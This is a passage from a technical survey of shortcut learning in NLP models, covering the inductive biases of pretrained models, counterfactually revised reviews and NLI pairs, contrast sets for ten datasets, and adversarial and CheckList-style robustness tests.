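Removing the Quora counterexamples eliminated most of the gain, while removing those in MNLI made little difference. The additional datasets thus mainly helped BERT make better use of the few counterexamples in the Quora data. Its best score was still well below the 68.7% that a model could get by always predicting no.

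Pretraining can also change which rule a model prefers when the data fit two rules equally well. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. The models could learn to represent grammatical features fairly early in pretraining, but they needed far more text before they preferred them over superficial ones.

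### Predicting which feature a model will use

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) examines this gap between encoding a feature and using it. Other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy. That information is enough to solve the subject-object swaps in HANS, but fine-tuned BERT often fails on them. The paper proposes that whether a model uses the intended feature depends on how easily it can extract that feature compared with the shortcut, and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

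They measure the first with minimum description length (MDL). Imagine sending someone the value of a feature for every text in a dataset. The sender transmits the values in blocks, and each block is encoded with the help of a classifier trained on the previous ones. If the feature is easy to extract, the classifier soon predicts it well, and the whole message takes few bits. The relative extractability of the intended feature is

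MDL(shortcut) / MDL(intended feature),

so a higher ratio means that the intended feature is easier to extract.

Their first experiment used a small network without pretraining and sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, and the intended feature varied. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, detecting it took about 290 bits, roughly as few as detecting the shortcut. The network learned to rely only on the 1 once 0.1% of the training examples contained the shortcut without the intended feature. When the intended feature was a match between the first and last numbers, detecting it took about 398,000 bits, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

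The second experiment used pretrained models and 20 artificial datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. In one dataset, the intended feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical, but the shortcut is still present because "lawyer" is singular.

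For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples a model needed to classify almost everything correctly. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 used it even without counterexamples.

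These are correlations, and the researchers did not change a feature's extractability to see whether the model's behaviour would change too. But their account fits the results on MNLI, where the share of exceptions to the strict overlap rule is at most 0.2%, close to the lowest nonzero rate in their experiments, 0.1%. At such rates, a model is likely to learn the intended rule only if it can extract the relevant grammar about as easily as it can match words.

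### Chance in pretraining

All 100 BERT models shared one pretrained encoder, and McCoy, Min and Linzen expected more variation if pretraining were also repeated. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this in an artificial setting. They pretrained 278 small models, differing only in their seed, on statements about distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the main test mixed the two groups.

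The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Half the models scored at least 89% on new examples of the kind they had trained on, but this score was a poor predictor of accuracy on the mixed test. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually affected results much less than changing the pretraining seed, except in models of middling quality. BERT, whose HANS results depend heavily on the fine-tuning seed, may be a similar borderline case.

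To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two of the poor models to imitate the internal vectors of one of the best. After fine-tuning, the two models scored 28% and 27% on the mixed test. Imitating the good model's outputs instead left them at about 7%, so the good model's advantage came from how it represented the cities internally.

Yang and Park found a similar effect in Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model released in ten versions pretrained with different seeds. The task was to combine two facts about invented people, such as a person's city and the city's country. Making the weakest version imitate a stronger version's vectors raised its accuracy from 22.2% to 40.3%. A control that only kept its vectors close to their original values reached 25.6%. Neither task involves word overlap, and they could not identify which property of the vectors is responsible for the effect.

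## Reviews and sentence pairs rewritten to reverse their labels

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) paid people to edit film reviews and SNLI pairs just enough to make a different label correct. The text the editors left unchanged then appears with more than one label, so it should no longer predict the label. This method doesn't require anyone to identify a shortcut first, whereas HANS and PAWS each supply counterexamples to one that researchers already suspected. The revisions work well as a test, but researchers disagree about their value as training data.

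### A causal definition of "spurious"

Kaushik and colleagues use the causal view of spurious associations, which Eisenstein later compared with the statistical view. In the causal view, an association between a feature and a label is spurious if it comes from confounding, meaning that a third factor influences both and neither influences the other. Changing the feature would then not change the correct label.

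In IMDb film reviews, "horror" is a sign of a negative review and "romantic" a sign of a positive one. Replacing "horror" with "romantic" would change the film's genre but not the reviewer's opinion, whereas replacing "captivating" with "mind numbing" would change the opinion.

No program could reliably change the sentiment of a text and nothing else, so Kaushik and colleagues relied on human editors.

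### How the workers revised the texts

Each worker on Mechanical Turk saw a text and a new label. The instructions were to edit the text so that the new label was correct, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes.

For the reviews, the researchers left out the longest fifth of the IMDb data and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. Two workers revised each review. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. This left 2,440 reviews, each of which they paired with one revision chosen at random. The workers used a variety of strategies:

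| Strategy | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Replace modifiers | "thoroughly captivating thriller-drama" | "thoroughly mind numbing thriller-drama" |
| Turn a fact into a hope | "The world of Atlantis … is fantastic" | "The world of Atlantis … is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Add a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Change the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

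For SNLI, the researchers sampled 2,500 pairs. Some workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. Others kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise, so each pair received four revisions. With the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker changed the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" (entailment) to "Students are on the soccer field" (contradiction). Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers settled any disagreements. After discarding about 9% of the data, they had 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 revised ones.

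A revision took four or five minutes and paid 65 cents, while a check paid 15 cents. The whole study cost $10,778.14.

To measure how far editors agreed about what to change, the researchers had two workers' revisions of each review to compare. They divided the number of positions that both workers had edited by the number that at least one had edited. This ratio averaged 25.5%. It was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks and 16.2% for those of more than 300. Because a long review can be reversed in many ways, low agreement doesn't mean the revisions were bad, but it does mean that the words one editor leaves alone may still matter to the sentiment.

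### Results on the reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on different mixtures of original and revised reviews. The SVM in the table is a simple classifier that gives each word a weight and ignores word order. The figures are accuracy in % on original / revised test reviews:

| Training reviews | SVM | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
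| 1,707 revised | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,414 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |

After training on original reviews, the BiLSTM's accuracy falls from 79.3% on originals to 55.7% on revised reviews, and the SVM's falls to chance. BERT loses only about five points, perhaps because its pretraining exposed it to more varied text. Training on both kinds of review recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the models score up to about two points lower on original reviews than they do after training on a set of the same size containing only originals.

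Classifiers trained only on the revised reviews also fail on the originals, because the revisions reverse the spurious correlations instead of removing them. Suppose 100 original reviews contain "horror" and 70 of them are negative. The editors keep the word and change the sentiment, so 70 of the 100 revised reviews are positive. A classifier trained only on the revisions would learn to associate "horror" with positive reviews. In the combined data, the word occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it does not predict sentiment. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" were among the SVM's strongest cues when it trained on either kind of review alone, but not when it trained on both.

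The revised reviews are therefore an unusually harsh test, because the unedited cues point to the wrong label. In text from a new source, many of those cues would be uninformative instead. A model can score near 50% on the revised reviews because its shortcuts offset its knowledge of opinion words.

The revised reviews also seem to have artefacts. The SVM scored 91.2% on revised reviews when trained on revised reviews, but only 80.0% on originals when trained on the same number of originals. Editors probably chose more obvious opinion words than the reviewers had, and "great", "good" and "best" top the list of words they inserted to make a review positive. BERT also told revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so a model might learn separate rules for each kind.

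Results on text from other sources suggest that this is not the main effect. Training BERT on the combined data instead of 3,414 originals raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

### Results on the sentence pairs

BERT had much more trouble with the revised SNLI pairs, especially those with a new premise (accuracy in %):

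| Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,332 with revised premise | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,332 with revised hypothesis | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| All of these (8,330) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,330 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

The pairs with a revised premise keep the original hypothesis, which was written for a label that is now wrong. A hypothesis-only BiLSTM trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on the revised ones. Each hypothesis occurs with two new premises, one for each of the other labels, and the classifier gives both pairs the same label because it receives only the hypothesis. If it gives the original label, it gets both pairs wrong, and otherwise it gets exactly one right. Its expected score is therefore (1 − 0.69)/2,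 or 15.5%. BERT scored 54.3%, far above that, so it must make considerable use of the premise.

Training on a mix of original and rewritten pairs made the hypotheses less informative, but they still contained some cues to the label. The hypothesis-only BiLSTM scored 44.0% on original pairs after training on 8,330 mixed pairs, compared with 60.2% after training on the same number of original pairs. Always predicting the most common label would score 34.7%.

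Training on more of the original data also helped. BERT trained on 500,000 original pairs did better on revised hypotheses than BERT trained on the 8,330 mixed pairs, but it still did 10 points worse on revised premises.

### Do the revisions make better training data?

A model trained on revised pairs could do well on test pairs by the same editors because it has learned the editors' habits. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) therefore tested models on MNLI, which has text from many more genres. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and revised pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the 1,700 originals alone.

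Training on the mixed pairs worked better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues point to a lack of variety. The mixed data contain 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data, because a minimal edit repeats most of the original text. On test items with "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis, training on the mixed data led to lower accuracy than training on the 1,700 originals. Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for revisions as training data if revising a pair takes as long as writing a new one.

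Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an account of when revisions should help. In their simplest model, a hidden factor *z* influences two features, but only *x*₁ influences the label *y*:

*x*₁ = *bz* + noise, *x*₂ = *cz* + noise, *y* = *ax*₁ + noise.

If a linear model observes *x*₁ exactly, it gives *x*₂ a weight of zero. If it observes *x*₁ with an error, *x*₂ becomes useful as a second source of information about *x*₁. With *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, a variance of 1 for *z* and each noise term, and an observation error of variance *v*, the weights are

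*w*₁ = 3/(3 + 2*v*) and *w*₂ = *v*/(3 + 2*v*).

They are 1 and 0 without observation error, and 0.6 and 0.2 when *v* = 1. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues suggest that a network's imperfect processing of a text has a similar effect. Editing changes *x*₁ and the label but not *x*₂, which breaks the link between *x*₂ and the label.

If the edited words correspond to *x*₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should do the most harm on new sources. Replacing the unedited words should make a model rely more on *x*₁ and so transfer relatively well. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

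| Words replaced | SVM, IMDb | SVM, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by workers | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| Left unedited | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The edited words clearly matter more on Yelp. The evidence about the unedited words is weaker, since the SVM scored only 1.5 points higher without them and BERT scored 13.6 points lower. The researchers call their analysis speculative and note that revisions may not help if the spurious association also holds in the new data. For example, a link between genre and sentiment in book reviews would be useless for reviews of kitchen appliances but might hold for audiobooks.

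### Edits that hide relevant features

The explanation assumes that the edits change everything relevant to the label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example in which they don't. The premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor could reverse the label by changing "eating" to "drinking", but changing "two" to "three" would also have worked. After the first edit, "two" appears in both an entailment and a contradiction, so a model trained on the pair may learn that the number doesn't matter, through the same mechanism that makes "horror" uninformative.

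Joshi and He analyse a linear model with relevant and spurious features of equal total strength. If the edits cover less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the relevant features' squared strength, training on the revisions leads to a larger error than training on the originals alone. The exact figure depends on the model's simple assumptions, but the problem also occurs in real data.

They sorted the SNLI revisions by type of edit and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 revisions of a single type. The baseline was 1,400 ordinary pairs (accuracy in %):

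| Training data | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on either kind of revision improved accuracy on edits of the same type and reduced it on the others. Including more types of edit without increasing the number of examples raised accuracy on MNLI. The mixed data worked better than ordinary pairs up to about 2,000 examples, but ordinary pairs worked better beyond that, presumably because each increase in their number kept adding new kinds of evidence.

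The benefit also depends on the model. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was about the same after training on revisions (60.2%) as after training on ordinary pairs (59.7%), but RoBERTa's was lower (70.0%, compared with 73.8%). RoBERTa, the stronger model, apparently learned more from the variety in ordinary data.

The SNLI editors also repeated some habits of the original writers. Among hypotheses with a negation word, contradictions were more common in the mixed data than in the originals. On MNLI items with a negation word but a label other than contradiction, models trained on the mixed data reached 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary pairs.

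These results don't refute the gains on product reviews and tweets, because the tasks differ. Genre words are irrelevant to sentiment, and a review usually contains several opinion words, while almost any word in an NLI pair can decide the label. Looser edits may also be better for sentiment. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that loosely edited, machine-written revisions improved accuracy on new sources more than minimal edits did.

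### Words that a model should not ignore

Negation complicates the causal definition because the association between "not" and contradiction is partly causal. Joshi and colleagues argue that "not" can be necessary for the correct label. Crowd workers' habit of adding negations makes the association stronger than the word's meaning justifies, but making a model insensitive to "not" would remove the causal part along with the excess.

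To compare such a feature with an irrelevant one, they added "!!" to some MNLI hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. They then balanced the labels among the examples with "!!" and trained RoBERTa-large on only those examples. The model did about equally well on examples without "!!". When they instead trained it on only high-overlap examples with balanced labels, it did poorly on low-overlap examples, especially entailments. High-overlap entailments often depend on synonyms, such as "whole week" and "entire week", while low-overlap ones may require other knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold.

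They also used a method that repeatedly removes from the model's vectors any direction that reveals a chosen feature. Removing information about "!!" made little difference to accuracy, but removing information about word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments, which are the examples that debiasing is meant to help.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that balancing the labels may not be enough for features of this kind, and that models also need more examples of the rarer combinations. They suggest collecting revisions that control for a specific feature, instead of letting workers choose what to edit.

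### Revisions by language models

In an early attempt to automate the editing, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tried four programs that rewrite a review to reverse its sentiment. After training on original reviews and these rewrites, BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews. It scored 83.3% when human revisions replaced the automated rewrites, and 80.0% when additional original reviews did.

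Large language models can follow more exact instructions. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used them to target known artefacts in SNLI. The method has four steps:

1. A program scores each two-word sequence *w* for each label *l* by log count(*w*, *l*) · log[*P*(*l*|*w*)/*P*(*l*)], which favours sequences that are both frequent and strongly tied to one label. "Nobody is" comes first for contradiction, the label of every SNLI hypothesis that contains it.
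2. For hypotheses with the top 20 sequences, the language model GPT-5 mini rewrites the premise with as few changes as possible. It turns entailments into contradictions and contradictions into entailments, and half of the neutral pairs into each.
3. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each result, and only those that both accept remain.
4. A small classifier that has already learned SNLI, ELECTRA-Small, trains further on 14,631 originals and their revisions. In each of three passes, the program mixes in an equal amount of randomly chosen SNLI data.

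The test set contains 468 originals and their revisions. Consistency is the share of these 468 for which the model labels both versions correctly (all figures in %):

| ELECTRA-Small | Ordinary SNLI | Original and revised items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Trained on originals and revisions only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| With random SNLI data mixed in | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

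Mixing in ordinary data thus avoided most of the loss on SNLI without reducing the gain in consistency. Román Jaimes attributes the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. A change in the label proportions may also have contributed. The method never creates neutral pairs, so only a sixth of the originals and revisions are neutral, compared with a third of SNLI.

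The gain in consistency is harder to interpret because the same language models wrote and checked both the training and the test revisions, and both sets target much the same kind of word sequence. ELECTRA-Small may have learned patterns in the rewriting as well as how to use the premise better. Some cues also remain. For example, "nobody is" now occurs equally often with entailment and contradiction but still never with neutral. Román Jaimes tested only ELECTRA-Small, and not on human revisions, HANS or MNLI.

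Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, did test on the human revisions by Kaushik and colleagues. Their method has a language model edit a text and shows the result to a classifier. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change to the target label, the language model receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that influenced it most, and tries again. They then trained classifiers on originals plus revisions from the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2. The ranges cover six kinds of feedback (accuracy in %):

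| Training data | IMDb, original | IMDb, human revisions | SNLI, original | SNLI, human-revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 77.9 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| With human revisions | 92.7 | 91.3 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| With *iFlip* revisions | 87.9–93.1 | 71.1–90.9 | 37.5–44.1 | 33.8–36.9 |

On film reviews, the best machine revisions were about as useful as human ones. On SNLI they barely helped, though the baseline of 40.9% shows that the classifier had hardly learned the task. The method also accepts an edit as soon as the classifier changes its answer, even if the correct label hasn't changed. Training on such an edit with the target label would teach the model a wrong answer.

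Even getting a classifier to change its prediction is harder in NLI than in classifying sentences by topic. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters revise texts in six languages. The revisions changed a classifier's prediction in 73% to 92% of cases for topic classification, but only 34% to 51% for NLI. The language models' most common fault was copying the original text with little or no change.

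## Contrast sets for ten datasets

Kaushik and colleagues got their revisions from crowd workers and used them partly as training data. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that the researchers who build a dataset should edit its test items themselves and use the edited items only for testing. They did this for ten existing datasets, and models scored lower on the edited items in all ten.

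### The neighbourhood of a test item

Gardner and colleagues propose contrast sets to address gaps that a test set shares with the training data, such as the near absence of the word "cat" from entailments in SNLI. Filling every gap would take far too many new items, so they write slight variations of some existing items instead.

They think of a decision boundary as a division of all possible inputs into regions with different labels. They pick a test item *x*, called the pivot, and consider every input *x*′ within a small distance ε of it. Together with their correct labels *y*′, these inputs form the local decision boundary:

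{(*x*′, *y*′) | *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε}

Here *d* measures how much two inputs differ. A contrast set is any sample from this collection, usually one whose labels differ from the pivot's. Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the pivot.

In practice, experts judge what counts as a small edit, because no good measure of distance between texts exists. A good edit changes the correct label but leaves most of the text as it was, including any artefacts. A model that relies on those artefacts will give the old answer.

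### How the experts edited DROP

DROP is a reading comprehension dataset whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Its paragraphs come from Wikipedia and mostly describe American football games, census results or wars. Crowd workers wrote the questions, and patterns in their writing make some questions too easy. For instance, the most common answer to "How many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events typically follow the order of the paragraph.

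Gardner and colleagues made three kinds of edit:

- They added a reasoning step. Many football questions already had several, such as asking for the difference in yards between a team's first touchdown and its last, but questions about other topics usually did not.
- They reversed part of the meaning, for instance by changing "shortest" to "longest", or asked which countries did something instead of how many.
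- They changed the order of events in the question or the paragraph, or swapped the dates of two events.

Swapping the dates targets one of the patterns. A model that always picks the event mentioned first may be right about the original paragraph, but it will be wrong after the swap.

Three people wrote and checked 947 edited items in about 16 hours, about one minute each. Film reviews took about seven minutes each. Sentences for grammatical analysis took 10 to 15 minutes, because few sentences allowed the right kind of edit and the annotator had to redo part of the analysis.

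The editors did not check their edits against a model. Someone who sees a model's answers while editing will tend to write whatever makes that model fail, and the resulting test will reflect that model's weaknesses. Other researchers have done this on purpose, as in Adversarial NLI. Gardner and colleagues accept using a model on a few trial edits to decide which phenomena to focus on, but not during the editing itself.

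### Scores of models and people

The table covers the nine text-only datasets. The scores are accuracy, F1 or the percentage of exactly correct answers, depending on the dataset. Consistency is given as a percentage.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Edits / sets | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 488 / 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
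| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | RoBERTa | 217 / 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a paragraph | RoBERTa | 339 / 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Numerical reasoning about a paragraph | MTMSN | 947 / 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | CogCompTime 2.0 | 401 / 239 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to | XLNet-QA | 700 / 415 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
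| UD English | Attachment of prepositional phrases | Biaffine parser | 150 / 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES | Applying cause and effect to a new situation | RoBERTa | 974 / 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | Typical duration, order and frequency of events | RoBERTa | 646 / 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The consistency figures are not comparable between datasets because the model has to get every edit in a set right, and a BoolQ set contains almost five edits on average while an IMDb set contains only one.

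The IMDb figures also show that when BERT misclassified a review in a pair, it nearly always gave the same answer before and after the edit. If it had never been wrong on both reviews in a pair, its consistency would have been 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0%, and every pair with two errors would have raised that figure. Its actual consistency was 77.8%, so it almost never got both wrong. The two reviews in a pair have opposite labels, so BERT could get exactly one right only by giving both the same answer.

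Lower scores could simply mean that the edited items are harder. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions for each of four datasets, leaving out the people who had written the edits:

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Drop for people | Drop for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
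| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

On three of the datasets, human scores barely fell. On Quoref they fell nearly half as much as the model's, so harder questions probably explain some of the model's drop. There are no human scores for DROP and MC-TACO, where the models' scores fell the most.

A breakdown of 100 edited DROP items provides some indirect evidence that extra difficulty is not the main reason for the lower scores. Adding a reasoning step makes a question harder for anyone, but MTMSN did best on these items, with an F1 score of 67.5. It scored 53.2 on items with a reversed meaning and 47.3 on those with reordered events.

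### A parser that kept its answer

The clearest result comes from parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase modifies the noun "talks". If the sentence ends in "with great urgency" instead, that phrase modifies the verb "demanded". Gardner and colleagues edited 150 sentences this way, half from noun to verb and half from verb to noun.

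The parser attached the phrase correctly in 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones. It got both versions right in only 17.3% of the pairs. If its errors in the two versions were independent, that figure would be 0.647 × 0.460 = 29.8%, and tossing a coin between the two attachments would give 25%.

These percentages correspond to 97, 69 and 26 out of 150, from which the other combinations follow:

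| | Edited sentence right | Edited sentence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 26 | 71 |
| Original wrong | 43 | 10 |

In 114 of the 150 pairs, the parser was right about exactly one of the two sentences. Usually only two attachments are plausible, and the edit changes which one is correct, so this suggests that the parser mostly made the same choice both times. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, since 26 is more than six standard deviations below the 45 expected if errors were independent.

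Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser analyzes each combination of words, such as "demanded talks with", in a fixed way, largely regardless of what comes after it. An ordinary test would probably not reveal this, because any given three-word combination is rare. However, the chosen sentences are unusually difficult. For prepositions in general, the parser's accuracy on the original data was about 79%.

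### Edits that should not change the answer

Many other tests change the text but keep the correct answer. Ho and colleagues list 11 such methods for reading comprehension and four that change the answer.

In an early example, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a distracting sentence to paragraphs from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", picked the fake answer "Central Park", and turned the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and discarded any sentence that contradicted the real answer. The program then added the sentence to the end of the paragraph.

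Across 16 models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the program chose whichever of up to five such sentences lowered the model's score most. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 in the same test, mostly because choosing the worst of several attempts also counts ordinary slips. With one randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2 and the models between 30.4 and 56.0. In the four models examined more closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

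Training on such paragraphs raised one model's score from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers it saw in training.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, combined both approaches in CheckList, a method for testing language models that borrows from software engineering. The user lists abilities that the task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each:

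- A minimum functionality test consists of simple items with known labels, such as "The food is not poor" for sentiment.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should not matter, such as changing the destination in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should affect the prediction in a known way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet, for instance, should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

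They applied CheckList to BERT and RoBERTa models that had learned to identify duplicate questions from the Quora data and scored about 91% on the ordinary test. The figures are failure rates in %:

| Edit | Correct response | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym | Keep the answer | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Change the same name in both questions | Keep the answer | 11.8 | 9.4 |
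| Change a name in only one question | Answer "not duplicates" | 35.1 | 30.1 |

The models sometimes changed their answer when they should have kept it, and often treated questions about different people or places as duplicates. RoBERTa almost always labeled pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" as non-duplicates, although they mean the same thing. It also always labeled pairs like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" as duplicates, although the second question reverses who supports whom.

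### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

A single shortcut can cause both kinds of error. Suppose a reading comprehension model takes its answer from the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Changing "shortest" to "longest" in the question barely affects the overlap, so the model gives the same answer even though the correct one is now different. The added sentence about NBC also overlaps heavily with the question, so the model switches to an answer from that sentence when it should keep its original answer. Jia and Liang call the models they tested "overly stable" because the models do not distinguish ABC from NBC.

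Training a model to avoid one kind of error can also make the other more common. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, with pictures of handwritten digits. A common defence trains a model to give the same answer for all changes below a certain size. The defence works only if every change that alters the correct label is larger than that limit, but changing just 20 pixels turned one picture of a 3 into a 5.

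One digit-recognition model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images under any change up to a certain size. Tramèr and colleagues made changes by hand within that limit that turned the digits into different ones, and the model agreed with people about the new digit in only 12% of cases. In text, the size of a change is an even poorer guide to whether the meaning has changed, because a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace most of the words and preserve it.

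Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same trade-off in NLI. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI while randomly replacing words with synonyms. Synonym attacks then changed its answer on 10% of the items it had got right, compared with 31% after ordinary training. However, attacks could replace a word with its antonym without changing the model's answer on 67% of items, up from 56% after ordinary training. Antonyms don't always change the correct label, so these last two figures probably overstate both models' errors.

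Chen and colleagues then trained the model to represent synonym edits as similar to the original and antonym edits as different from it. The two rates were then 28% and 33%, both lower than after ordinary training, with almost no loss of accuracy on MNLI. The trade-off is not inevitable, although the protection against synonym attacks was much weaker than before.

### What a contrast set can establish

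Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can show that a model lacks an ability but not that it has one. The experts write only a few of the many possible edits, and a model can get those right through a different shortcut, as RoBERTa may have done on the mirrored argument comprehension test. Adding edits to a set can't raise consistency, so a measured score is only an upper limit on how well the model handles the whole neighbourhood.

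Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about CheckList. Three commercial sentiment classifiers correctly labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but they could still be unfair in ways that such a simple test doesn't detect.

The results also depend on what the experts decide to test. The parsing edits cover only prepositional phrases, so a parser could handle these well but still fail on other structures. For BoolQ, which consists of real Google search questions, the experts had no clear list of abilities to cover, so they used a mixture of edits.

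Most of the datasets also have few contrast sets. BoolQ has only 70, so the 95% confidence interval for its 59% consistency is roughly 47% to 71% from sampling error alone. This is precise enough to show that RoBERTa often fails, but not to rank two models a few points apart.

### Writing the edits automatically

Programs could produce much larger contrast sets, but Gardner and colleagues doubted that programs could reliably write edits that change the label, because finding the new label usually requires a system that can already do the task. Later methods avoid some of this difficulty by using rules to derive the new label from the old one.

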